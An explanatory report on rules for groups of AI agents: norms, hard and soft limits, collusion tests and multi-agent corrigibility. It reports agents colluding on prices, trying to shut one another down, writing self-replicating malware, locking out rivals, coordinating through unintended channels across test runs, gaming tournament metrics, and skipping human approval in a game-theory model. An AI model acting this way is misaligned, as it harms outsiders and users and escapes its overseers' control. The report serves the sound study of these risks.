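# Rules for groups of cooperating AI agents: what they may do together, and how the limits are enforced

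## Agent groups and the kinds of rules that bind them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and messages, with little human direction. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Two or more agents form an agent group when their actions affect one another and they can coordinate, either by sending messages or by watching each other. Computer scientists have worked on rules for such groups since the early 1990s. The need for rules became pressing once companies began to run agents built on large language models, because a group can do harm even when each member, taken alone, behaves well.

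An agent often has more than one principal. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists four parties who may have a claim on how a single agent behaves: its developer, the organisation that deploys it, the operator and the end user. Their interests may conflict, and technical methods alone cannot settle whose come first, because that is partly a question of governance.

### How groups come about

In the simplest case, one owner deploys the whole group. A firm might give each of two advertising campaigns its own agent and put both under one marketing manager. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, give the usual reasons for using several agents instead of one: parts of the task must happen separately and at the same time, a single agent handling the whole task would be too complex, or the owner wants the work to continue if one agent fails. A single owner can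 choose the models, write all the instructions and close any channel between the agents.

When the agents on a platform have different owners, no one has full control over all of them. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) describes a building in which agents from different vendors act for occupants, owners and operators who want partly incompatible things from the same heating and power. Whoever runs the building can decide which agents to admit and which commands to carry out, but not how each agent works internally.

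Agents can also find each other and form a spontaneous group, which nobody set up and which often has members from several principals. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports a finding by the UK AI Security Institute from August 2026. Instances of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had also found a channel that nobody meant them to have.

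### Norms, limits and sanctions

A norm is a rule about what agents in a group ought, may or must not do. Whoever sets a norm can enforce it with a hard or a soft limit. A hard limit, which the older literature calls regimentation, makes the forbidden action impossible. In Ghoroghi's building, a checking system between the agents' decisions and the machinery blocks any command that breaks the rules. A soft limit leaves the action possible, but an agent that takes it receives a penalty, a lower score or a loss of reputation. For example, an agent that draws more than its share of power still gets the power but is penalized.

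A sanction is a penalty imposed on an agent after it breaks a rule, such as a fine, a suspension or removal from the group. Its effect depends on whether the agent, or the principal behind it, has something to lose. Ghoroghi notes that sanctions work only to the extent that agents value what the institution controls. A hard limit doesn't depend on what agents value, but it needs a checker that recognises the forbidden action, and checkers make mistakes.

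A group constitution is a written set of rules for a whole agent group, with priorities among the rules and a procedure for changing them. The rules may be enforced by hard limits, by sanctions, or not at all.

### From traffic laws for robots to rules in plain language

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) starts from the case of a mixed-owner group. A Stanford project planned to fill a building with about 100 mobile robots, and individual members of the department would each program their own. Having one person program them all was unrealistic, and robots that negotiated at every near-collision might do little else. The paper proposes a middle course, the social law, which is a restriction that the designers fix in advance and that every programmer obeys and can count on the others to obey. For example, if all robots keep to the right of the path,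 they avoid head-on collisions without a traffic controller or negotiation.

Shoham and Tennenholtz studied traffic laws for robots on a grid of *n* by *n* points. Their first law sends every robot round one snaking loop through all the points, without pause. No robots collide, and each reaches any target in a number of steps that grows with *n*², but a robot may have to tour the whole grid to get to a nearby point. A more flexible law assumes that robots can sense others one step away. It lays a coarse grid of one-way lanes over the fine one and gives priority at junctions to the robot that arrived first. Robots can then plan routes close to the best possible. They also proved that designing such laws automatically is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves all large cases efficiently.

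The guarantee held only "provided that all programmers abide by the law". Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, conceded that obeying some laws may be irrational when different designers build the agents. He therefore looked for stable laws, under which neither of two agents can improve its worst possible outcome by breaking the law while the other obeys. He also distinguished laws, which forbid some actions and let the agents choose among the rest, from conventions, which prescribe one joint action. Some encounters that have no stable convention do have a stable law, but others have neither. In those cases a designer cannot rely on self-interest, and something outside the agents has to enforce the rule.

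Research on normative multi-agent systems turned obligations, permissions and prohibitions into explicit data that software could reason about and check. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen wrote an introduction to the field for *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2005), the proceedings of a symposium at the convention of AISB, a British AI society. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes how the engineering counterpart, the electronic institution, kept the rules of interaction (roles, admissible messages and permitted transitions between stages) separate from the agents' internals. A software layer called AMELI ran the institution as a service. An agent that entered an auction as a buyer could send only the messages allowed to buyers at that stage, whatever program had produced them. Monitoring was the persistent weakness, because an institution that tracks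 only part of what agents do will miss violations.

*Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) compares how a buyer's agent asks for a price before and after agents began to use language models. Under the older standard, the agent sent a structured message with a field that marked it as a request, in a vocabulary both sides had agreed on beforehand. A language-model agent writes in ordinary language that it wants to know how much item 66A costs. The newer agents can negotiate meaning and handle situations for which no protocol exists, but their designers have given up formal guarantees because ordinary language is ambiguous and the same prompt can produce different responses.

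A prohibition can now be a sentence in an agent's instructions, which anyone can write and which may cover cases that no programmer listed. But the sentence works only while it is in the prompt, because prompt text does not change what the model has learned, and the model reads it along with everything else there. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe a policy in a prompt as an instruction with no binding incentive behind it. In their simulated markets, a written ban on collusion brought no reliable improvement.

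### Three things called constitutional

The word "constitutional" now covers three quite different arrangements, and claims about one of them often do not carry over to the others.

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, is a training technique. A model criticises and revises its own outputs against principles in ordinary language, and the training shapes that one model's dispositions. A prompt constitution is a fixed set of written rules in the instructions of an agent that is already trained, as in the "Constitutional" condition of the market experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. A third kind of constitution binds a whole group of agents while the agents are running. Ghoroghi sets four conditions for this kind: its rules bind every agent admitted, whoever built it; they govern how lower rules are created, change and lapse; they are harder to amend than those lower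 rules; and mechanisms separate from the agents enforce them.

Papers use "constitutional" to mean different things. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use "Constitutional" for rules with no enforcement. Their "Institutional" condition, in which outside software applies sanctions from a public rulebook, is much closer to what Ghoroghi means by constitutional. The failure of "constitutional" rules in a market experiment is therefore evidence only about unenforced rules written into prompts.

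Ghoroghi regards training and runtime rules as complements, arguing that no society has relied on good character alone. A more practical reason to combine them in a mixed group is that the platform's operator did not train most of the agents on it.

### Why rules for each agent do not add up

A group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe. Hammond and colleagues sort group failures into three types, and in all three, every agent may be following its own instructions exactly.

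Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to act compatibly. In one experiment, one language model was trained on American driving rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which require the left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The models were versions of GPT-3.5 and are long out of date, but even a more capable model cannot tell from skill alone which convention an unfamiliar agent follows.

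Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could be better for some of them without making the others worse off. Anderson describes an Anthropic experiment in which several Claude agents worked on one codebase, with orders to convert it to different programming languages. The agents tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to self-replicating malware.

Collusion is cooperation among agents that benefits them or their principals at others' expense. It arises in settings that call for competition, such as a market where sellers secretly divide the customers among themselves. Telling agents to cooperate more would help with miscoordination and conflict but make collusion worse, so a rule that covers only how agents treat each other cannot be right for every group.

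A group of agents can also cause harm without any member breaking a rule, because each does only a small part. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude to split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and had then passed these to other Claude agents. A rule against helping with cyberattacks gives little protection when each agent sees only its own subtask. Anderson observes that a group may have dangerous capabilities that none of its members has, and that it may lack safety properties even when every member has them. Copies of one model are also liable to go wrong together.

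### Corrigible agents in an incorrigible group

Corrigibility is the clearest formal case of a lost safety property. An agent is corrigible if it cooperates when the people responsible for it try to correct, modify or shut it down, even though agents pursuing a goal have an incentive to resist by default. This definition comes from Soares and colleagues (2015), quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). Corrigibility is narrower than obedience. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one.

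*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) starts from a model with one agent and one human. The agent can act at once, wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off. It does not know the value *u* of its action to the human. The human knows *u* but makes errors, approving the action with probability e^(*u*/β) / (e^(*u*/β) + 1), where a larger β means more errors. The agent counts as corrigible if, by its own estimate, waiting is worth at least as much as acting or switching off. If its belief about *u* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this holds exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/2β. The agent therefore gains by waiting when it is unsure enough about *u* and the human is reliable enough.

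The version with several agents still has one human overseer, and all parties receive the same actual payoff, though the agents may disagree about what it is. The agents choose simultaneously and cannot communicate. Their beliefs are fixed, and each knows what the others believe. An agent is individually corrigible if it would wait when all the others are switched off. The group is corrigible if everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium (a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own) and if, in every equilibrium, each agent finds waiting at least as good as its other options.

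The worked example is the firm with two advertising agents. Each agent can launch its campaign without asking the manager, ask the manager first, or cancel the campaign permanently. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second gets 60%, and the joint payoff is 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with σ and β both equal to 1. The table gives the expected payoffs, with agent 1's first.

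| Agent 1 ↓ / Agent 2 → | Act | Wait | Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Wait | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

With the other agent off, each prefers to wait (0.49 against 0.48), so both are individually corrigible. If both are waiting, however, agent 1 does slightly better by acting (0.41 against 0.39), and once it acts, agent 2 does better by acting too (0.10 against 0.03). Both launch their campaigns without asking, and this is the only equilibrium in which neither agent randomises. By their own estimates, both end up worse off than if both had waited. They act because waiting would let the manager run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

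Whether corrigibility survives in a group depends on how the payoffs combine. If the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, the other agent's contribution cancels out of every comparison, and a group of any size is corrigible exactly when each member is. Small departures from additive payoffs break this equivalence. For example, an agent that expects 0.4 from its action waits when alone, because 0.4 is below the limit of 0.5. If joint action brings a bonus of 0.15, the agent's contribution when the other acts rises to 0.55, which is above the limit, so it stops asking.

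In the advertising example, 0.48 is just inside the same limit, but the failure can also occur further from it. The paper's test can be applied to an agent's marginal contribution, which is the joint payoff minus what the other agent would achieve alone. When the agents' beliefs mirror each other, as they do here, launching together remains an equilibrium at any expected value between 0.3 and 0.5, though waiting together can then be an equilibrium too. An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues illustrates this with two nations' cyber-defence agents, which earn 6 each if both wait and 3 each if both act. Both outcomes are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each agent expects the other to do.

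This work is mathematical and does not measure how often language-model agents behave this way. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether communication or taking turns would help the agents settle on waiting or give them new ways to mislead one another. They expect several principals to make the problem harder. The only earlier work on the question that they know of is *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025), which covers two-player games in which agents can always ask a human for supervision. The result still shows that certifying that each agent accepts oversight does not establish that the group will. It also suggests that, as a precaution, an owner who controls the design could divide the work so that the value of one agent's action depends as little as possible on what the others do.

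### The order of work

Someone designing a group therefore first has to decide what the agents may do together. The designer can then choose which limits should be hard and which soft, depending on how bad a breach would be and whether a machine can recognise one. The next step is to write the rules, including which take priority when they clash, and then to arrange enforcement through outside software, sanctions or agents that report one another. The designer also has to test the whole group under its rules, and usually returns to an earlier step to fix the problems found. A group that forms spontaneously goes through none of these steps, because no one is in place to carry them out.

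## Deciding what agents may do together

Before setting any limit, a designer needs a way to tell acceptable joint actions from unacceptable ones. A shared-interest bound allows agents to act together only where the action serves interests that their principals share and does not harm outsiders. The designer can apply this test to each joint action the agents propose. If two couriers' agents divide the streets between them so that both vans drive less, their plan should pass. If two sellers' agents agree on a price, they also serve an interest their principals share, but whether the agreement passes depends on how the designer has worded the test.

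"Shared-interest bound" is a working label, since this limit has no standard wording. Most of the literature instead defines collusion, the cooperation this limit rules out. Hammond and colleagues state that collusion has no universal definition but generally means secretive cooperation at someone else's expense. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) adds that the agents must depart from the rules the system's designer intended. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) does not require secrecy, and its definition covers cooperation at the expense of competitors, consumers or society. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) ignores how the agents value the outcome and lets the platform's operator decide which actions are harmful. Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues had already offered a general formal definition for learning agents in *Defining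 and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, but it has not become standard.

### Three versions of the test

Each version compares the joint action with a baseline, which is what would happen if the agents acted separately.

Under the mutual-gain version, agents may act together if every principal ends up better off than at the baseline. This version is the easiest to apply because the designer needs information only about the principals and can usually ask them for it.

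The no-loser version keeps that condition and also requires that no outsider end up worse off, so someone has to identify the outsiders and estimate how the action affects them.

Under the disclosure version, an arrangement passes if the principals and the people affected would accept it if they knew about it, so nobody has to quantify the harm. This fits the definitions that treat secrecy as a mark of collusion, since people tend to hide deals that others would refuse. But the test is hypothetical, so a confidential arrangement can still pass. For example, agents that find a security flaw may keep it secret until a fix is ready, since the software's users would presumably want them to.

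### Whether the principals really gain

Even the mutual-gain version is harder to apply than it looks, because an outcome that an agent scores as a gain may be a loss for its principal. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) study this problem mathematically in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. In a delegation game, each principal hands all decisions to one agent, and the agents play with or against one another. Every outcome has two sets of payoffs, the scores that the agents pursue and the values that the principals receive.

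In one example, two self-driving cars can each take the autobahn or a beachfront road. If both take the same road, they slow each other down. The table gives the first car's figure before the second's.

| First car, second car | Agents' scores | Value to passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Autobahn, autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Autobahn, beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beachfront, autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beachfront, beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

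Each agent scores more on the autobahn whatever the other car does, so both take it and the passengers get 2 and 3. Both passengers would be better off if the first car took the beachfront, but its agent's score would then fall from 3 to 2, so a mutual-gain test based on the agents' scores would reject the plan that suits both passengers best. Making the agents better at cooperating would not be enough to fix this. Agents that maximised their combined score might send either car to the beachfront, because their total is 8 either way. The passengers' total is 10 if the first car goes and 6 if the second does.

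Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, each running from 0 to 1.

Individual alignment compares an agent's preferences with its principal's. The method first puts both sets of payoffs on a common scale, because multiplying all of someone's payoffs by ten, or adding a constant, does not change what that person prefers. Alignment is then 1 minus half the distance between the rescaled payoffs, so identical preferences give 1 and exactly opposite preferences give 0. In a simplified calculation for the cars, the first agent gets 1/3 and the second gets 5/6.

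An agent's individual capability is the share of its attainable payoff that it secures, given what the other agents do. An agent that always makes its best reply has a capability of 1.

Collective alignment is the extent to which the agents want the same thing. It measures how far each agent's preferences are from those of an imaginary agent that cares only about the group's total welfare, with more weight given to agents with stronger preferences. The two cars have a collective alignment of 1/3.

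Collective capability is the extent to which the agents overcome their selfish incentives, whether by talking, making commitments or following norms. If the agents make no individual errors, a group scores 0 if it does no better than its worst equilibrium and 1 if it reaches the highest welfare it can.

These measures limit how much the principals can lose. Let *L* be the gap between the best average payoff the principals could have had and the one they get. In slightly simplified notation, Sourbut and colleagues prove that

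*L* ≤ (4*K*/*n*) Σ *m*ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + *r*[(*E* − *F*) + (1 − CC)(*B* − *E*)] + *R*

The first term adds up the agents' misalignment. IAᵢ is the individual alignment of agent *i*, *m*ᵢ is the strength of its principal's preferences, *n* is the number of principals, and *K* is a constant that depends on how distance is measured. The square bracket measures the agents' losses in terms of their own scores. *B* is the best average score they could reach, *E* is the average in the worst equilibrium of perfectly rational agents, and *F* is the average in the worst equilibrium when the agents' actual errors are included. CC is collective capability, and *r* converts the agents' scores into the principals' payoffs. The remainder *R* is zero if all the agents have the same goal, or if their scores give the principals the same relative weights as the principals' own payoffs do.

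A second bound uses collective alignment to limit how far the best achievable welfare can fall below an ideal in which every agent gets its favourite outcome at once. In that ideal, each car would score 6, but the best average they can reach is 4 because they cannot both drive alone on the autobahn.

None of the four measures is enough on its own, because each can take any value while the other three stay fixed. Sourbut and colleagues construct a game with two players and two actions in which both agents are perfectly aligned with their principals and perfectly rational, yet the only equilibrium loses almost all the achievable welfare. They get the same result in games where the agents' preferences are also arbitrarily close to agreeing. For any error rate above zero, there is also a game whose equilibrium would be ideal for rational agents but in which errors at that rate can bring the group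 close to the worst possible outcome.

Perfect individual alignment and perfect capability of both kinds guarantee only that no principal could gain without another losing. The agents' bargain may still favour one principal heavily. Something similar happened in an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), where several Claude agents had orders to convert the same codebase to different languages. In several runs, agents based on Mythos 5 agreed to settle the matter with a performance tournament. One agent looked for metrics that would seem neutral but favour its own language, Rust. It won, and the others gave up on their users' instructions. All three users may have been better off than if the agents had fought endlessly, but two of them didn't get what they had asked for.

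Sourbut and colleagues also generated random games with about ten outcomes each and varied one measure while holding the others at 0.9. The principals' average welfare rose with every measure, and in games this small, alignment mattered more than capability. Alignment is also easier to estimate from records of what agents did. Estimating capability requires watching the agents both alone and together, and knowing of better outcomes than the ones they reached. A designer with limited time should therefore probably check alignment first.

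The model covers only the welfare of principals, so it can support the mutual-gain version of the test but not the condition about harm to others.

### A deal that both firms like

An example constructed for this report shows how that omission can harm buyers. Two firms' agents sell the same product. The price is 100 − *Q*/2, where *Q* is the total number of units they sell, and each unit costs 40 to make. If each agent chooses its own output to maximise its firm's profit, each makes 40 units, the price is 60 and each firm earns 800. If the agents instead agree to make only 30 units each, the price rises to 70 and each firm earns 900. Buyers' surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they actually pay, falls from 1,600 to 900.

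The deal passes the mutual-gain version because both principals earn 100 more. It fails the no-loser version because the buyers lose 700, and the disclosure version because no buyer who understood the deal would accept it.

In a delegation game, the same deal would count as a success. Each agent pursues its firm's goals, and together they reach the highest available joint profit, so the principals lose no welfare. Collective capability rises from 0 to 1. Agents can use the same skills to escape a wasteful equilibrium or to fix prices.

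The agreement is fragile, though, because either firm could raise its earnings to about 1,013 by making 45 units while the other kept to 30. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, draw on research into human cartels to list the conditions that make collusion easier to sustain: a few parties meet repeatedly and can watch one another, newcomers find it hard to enter the market, members can detect and punish cheating, and outside monitoring is weak. A designer can use the list to decide where a loose test would be most dangerous. Agents on a shared platform often meet several of these conditions by default, because they interact constantly and can read one another's listings.

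Anthropic tested whether language-model agents would collude on price. It placed between three and eight agents in a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers of the same product each name a price. The agents had the same wholesale cost, and each had the goal of maximising its own profit. When Anthropic gave them a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In round 1 one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who covered which niches. By round 3 the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors. They kept colluding when Anthropic removed all direct channels, and matched prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

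The price floors are clear evidence of collusion because the agents stated what they were doing. The matching prices are weaker evidence on their own, because in the textbook version of this game, honest competitors with the same costs also end up charging the same price, equal to their cost. The size of the margin distinguishes collusion from competition, but Anthropic doesn't report the prices in these runs, which models played, or how many runs there were.

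Evidence from real markets suggests that pricing programs can push prices up without exchanging messages. Hammond and colleagues describe German petrol stations that began adopting adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017. Adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% in non-monopoly markets generally. These programs were much simpler than today's agents, setting prices from data such as past prices, competitors' behaviour and the weather.

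Agents that coordinate in this way never make a proposal that someone could examine. If the shared-interest bound applies only to explicit agreements, it will catch the price floors but miss the matching, so it also has to cover lasting patterns of behaviour.

### The boundary problem

Forbidding competing agents to coordinate at all would also prevent beneficial cooperation. Idowu and colleagues call the difficulty of distinguishing such cooperation from harmful collusion the boundary problem. Penalties that are too aggressive make agents overly cautious, so they stop cooperating in legitimate and efficient ways, while monitoring that is too weak misses real collusion. They argue that the boundary depends on context and is hard to draw with current detection methods. Their paper is conceptual and reports no new experiments.

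Restricting cooperation between agents can mean losing large benefits. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. With the model Mythos Preview, the group found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), while agents working independently found 21 using 6.5 million. These totals overstate the group's advantage, because about half of its finds were outside the directories that the independent agents were told to search. Within those directories, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per vulnerability. But only 12 vulnerabilities were found by both methods, so a ban on cooperation would have left most of the group's finds undiscovered.

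The agents in both experiments talked to one another freely, but the effects on outsiders were opposite. A rule about communication channels alone therefore cannot separate cooperation that should be allowed from cooperation that should not. The rule must also consider who gains and who loses, and each version of that test has its own difficulties.

### Who counts as an outsider

The mutual-gain version avoids this question by ignoring outsiders. That may be good enough for a group with one owner and no effect on anyone else, such as agents tidying a firm's internal files. It is not enough in a market, or anywhere else that agents can reach other people's systems. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* notes that none of the colluding agents ended up worse off in the Hugging Face attack, whose victim was a company outside the group.

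Under the no-loser version, someone has to list everyone who could lose, and customers are only the most obvious entry. Idowu and colleagues cite the European Commission's 2025 fine of 329 million euros on the delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo, which had agreed, among other things, not to poach each other's employees. A test that considered only customers would have missed the harm to workers, whose chances of a better offer shrank. The definition in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* includes society as a whole, which leaves nobody out, but a designer can't consult all of society about whether it has lost.

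Agents can also harm their own principals. Hammond and colleagues point out that AI collusion need not involve agents that would otherwise compete. Agents with compatible goals may cooperate in ways that none of their principals wants. The mutual-gain version covers this case, provided the designer measures gains to the principals rather than the agents' scores.

The disclosure version instead puts everyone the arrangement affects on the list. The difficulty is then deciding who can speak for them. Thousands of buyers cannot review each deal, and many will never know that a deal affected them. In practice, a representative such as a consumer body or a regulator would have to answer on their behalf.

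### Who measures the harm

Agents are poor judges of their own deals. In the two-firm example, both agents would correctly report that their principals had gained, and the principals would have no reason to object either.

The platform's operator is a natural choice to decide what agents may do together, and *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* gives it that role. This is practical because nobody needs to know what the agents value. But the operator has its own interests. Suppose the two firms sold through a platform. Their deal lowers revenue from 4,800 to 4,200 and raises profits from 1,600 to 1,800, so the operator would lose from the deal if it took a percentage of sales and gain if it took a percentage of profits. An operator paid from profits should not be the only judge of such a deal.

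Whoever does the measuring needs a baseline, and often no agreed one exists. Idowu and colleagues call for baselines specific to each domain, but warn that in new applications nobody may know what competitive behaviour looks like. The choice of baseline can change the result considerably. In the two-firm example, the buyers' loss of 700 assumes that the firms would otherwise compete by choosing quantities. If they would instead undercut each other until the price fell to cost, buyers' surplus without the deal would be 3,600 and their loss 2,700.

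To apply the no-loser version, an observer also needs cost data. Two honest competitors with a unit cost of 55 would make 30 units each and sell them at 70, just as the two colluders do with a unit cost of 40. An observer who knew only prices and quantities could not tell the two pairs apart. However, an agent has an incentive to overstate its costs.

Some harms do not appear in prices. Idowu and colleagues describe how three French mobile operators avoided offering low-cost options until a fourth company, Free Mobile, entered the market in 2012. A monitor comparing the prices of existing products could easily have missed the harm to customers, because it came from products that nobody offered.

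Agents with the same training data or architecture may act alike without any agreement, so similar behaviour does not prove coordination either. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents working on a game chose the same name for their branch of the code. Agents may also arrive at the same price by accident, and the effect on buyers is the same as if they had agreed on it. The no-loser version therefore works better for testing outcomes than for establishing guilt, and a designer who wants to punish agents will need further evidence.

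The disclosure version does not require a number, but it can be misread to mean that any public arrangement is acceptable. Idowu and colleagues recount a European case in which container shipping companies signalled future price rises through public announcements. The announcements helped the companies coordinate, just as the public listings board helped Anthropic's agents, and the Commission made them stop publishing such non-binding intentions. The designer should ask whether the people affected would agree to an arrangement, and should choose carefully who receives the information, because details that expose a cartel when sent to an auditor may help to run it when sent to every competitor.

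### Would a strict no-loser rule forbid competition?

Taken literally, the rule would forbid much such cooperation. Suppose, in a variation on the same example, that the first firm's agent and a supplier's agent find a better way to schedule deliveries. The first firm's unit cost falls from 40 to 34, and it shares the extra profit with the supplier through a fixed fee. The first firm now makes 48 units and the second firm makes 36. The price drops from 60 to 58, and buyers' surplus rises from 1,600 to 1,764. The first firm's earnings before the fee rise from 800 to 1,152, but the second firm's fall from 800 to 648.

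The deal benefits both principals and the buyers, but a strict no-loser rule forbids it because a rival outside the deal loses 152. Almost any agreement that makes one seller more attractive would fail the rule for the same reason. Definitions that list competitors among the victims of collusion have this problem unless they specify which losses count.

One fix is to add up the gains and losses of all outsiders. The delivery deal then passes, though only by 12, because the buyers gain 164 and the rival loses 152. The price-fixing deal still fails. But this rule lets agents seriously harm a few people as long as many others gain a little, which a designer may not want in cases involving safety or privacy.

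Another fix is to ignore losses that a competitor suffers only because customers got a better offer. This suits the purpose of a market more closely, but someone has to judge whether the offer really was better. A seller that wins customers with false claims should not benefit from the exception.

The wrong baseline can also make the rule block competition. Suppose the two firms are already colluding, and a designer uses the current situation as the baseline. A plan to return to competition would then fail the rule, because each firm would lose 100. The baseline therefore has to be independent action, even when the agents have not acted independently for some time.

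The disclosure version has the same weakness if every affected party has a veto, since the rival would block the delivery deal. It works better if the designer asks people to judge the general practice rather than the single case. A firm might well accept a rule that lets any seller improve its deliveries with a supplier, since it could do the same, but buyers would probably not accept a rule that lets any group of sellers restrict output.

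In a market where agents have different owners, the most defensible limit probably combines parts of all three versions. Every principal should gain by its own standards, and no one on a published list of protected outsiders should be worse off than if the agents competed independently. Losing customers to a rival's honestly better offer should not count as harm. If nobody can estimate the effects, the designer can describe the practice to the people affected, or to a body that represents them, and ask before the agents act.

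## Choosing which limits are hard and which are soft

After deciding which joint actions are acceptable, a designer needs a way to enforce each rule. Most groups need both hard and soft limits, and often only part of a rule suits a hard limit.

### Four criteria for a hard limit

A hard limit fails when its checker lets a violation through or blocks something legitimate. A soft limit fails when the penalty comes too late to help or takes away nothing that matters to the agent's goals. Four rough criteria follow from these failures, though no experiment has established them.

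The first is that software can recognise the violation before the act. A program can compare the amount in a payment request with a cap. But whether a sales message misleads its reader depends partly on what the reader already believes, and the message doesn't contain that information.

The harm that a hard limit prevents should also be irreversible. If the group can easily undo an action, it can usually let the action happen and correct it later. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes AgentBound, a system for checking agents' actions. Each site where an agent acts declares whether an action can be undone. The paper counts it as a failure if an agent takes an irreversible step when an equivalent reversible one was available, even if the agent had permission.

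A limit should be hard only if exceptions to it are rare, because it will apply even in cases its designer never imagined. Wrongly blocking an action should also do little harm. An office can wait until morning for a delivery of paper, but requiring approval to open smoke vents could cause a dangerous delay during a fire.

The last criterion matters more than it may seem, because violations are usually a small share of what agents do. Suppose a group takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are violations. A checker that catches 99% of violations and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate actions will stop about 10 violations and 100 legitimate actions. This is better than having no limit only if a violation does more than about ten times as much harm as a wrongful block.

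AgentBound's checker can return "review" as well as "permit" and "deny". In the example, sending every suspect action to a person would make mistakes less harmful, but someone would have to review about 110 cases a day.

Some hard limits need no checker, because the operator can withhold the ability to act. In Anthropic's experiment with agents ordered to convert one codebase to different languages, the agents had administrator rights on a shared machine. In many runs, one agent ended the dispute by locking the others' accounts or revoking their access. Without administrator rights, no agent could have done this, and the operator would not have needed software to distinguish a hostile lockout from routine maintenance. But the agents also used these rights to deploy code, so removing all those rights would have stopped the work.

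### Applying the criteria to four rules

The table applies the criteria to four rules that an agent group might plausibly have.

| Rule | Recognisable beforehand? | Irreversible harm? | Exceptions rare? | Wrongful block cheap? | Suggested limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Yes | Often | Yes, if the cap leaves some room | Usually | Hard |
| No deleting shared data | Mostly | Yes, without a backup | Fairly | Usually | Hard for permanent deletion |
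| Duty of honesty | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes | No | Soft, with hard checks on a few facts |
| Duty to share resources fairly | Only over time | Seldom | No | No | Soft, with a hard ceiling |

A spending cap is the easiest case, but the designer still has to define spending. An agent with a limit of 500 dollars per purchase can split a 900-dollar order into two, so the cap should cover total spending over some period. It should also count commitments, because a 40-dollar monthly subscription keeps charging after the first payment, and a cloud service may charge nothing until the end of the month.

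A ban on deletion has to cover every action with the same effect. An agent can destroy a file by overwriting it with an empty one, or by discarding the only key to an encrypted copy. Making deletion reversible is often easier than listing every method. If the storage system keeps old versions for 30 days, an ordinary deletion can be undone in that time, and a soft limit is enough. The hard limit then only has to protect the stored versions, which agents rarely have a good reason to touch.

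Honesty is hard to enforce in advance because a checker would have to know the truth. The checker might also block honest statements that look odd, and agents are less useful if they can't report surprising news. Some statements are easy to check. A platform can reject a listing whose stated stock exceeds the warehouse record, or a message sent under another agent's name. The group can penalize other false statements only after someone discovers them. How large the penalty should be, and how fast it should rise for repeat offenders, is a separate design problem.

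Fair sharing depends on circumstances that change quickly. If ten agents share 100 processors under a hard limit of ten each, and six agents are idle, 60 processors sit unused while the other four agents wait. A soft limit could let an agent take more than ten when there is spare capacity and penalize it only when others are waiting. A hard ceiling of, say, 70 processors per agent would still stop one faulty agent from taking all 100.

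A hard limit can stop an agent from acting but cannot make it act, so it can't directly enforce duties such as honesty and fair sharing. The usual workaround is to block something the agent wants until it has done its duty. For example, a platform can withhold an agent's next payment until the agent has filed its accounts, although it can't guarantee that the accounts are accurate.

### Who or what enforces the limit

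A rule written in an agent's prompt or trained into the model is neither a hard nor a soft limit unless something else enforces it.

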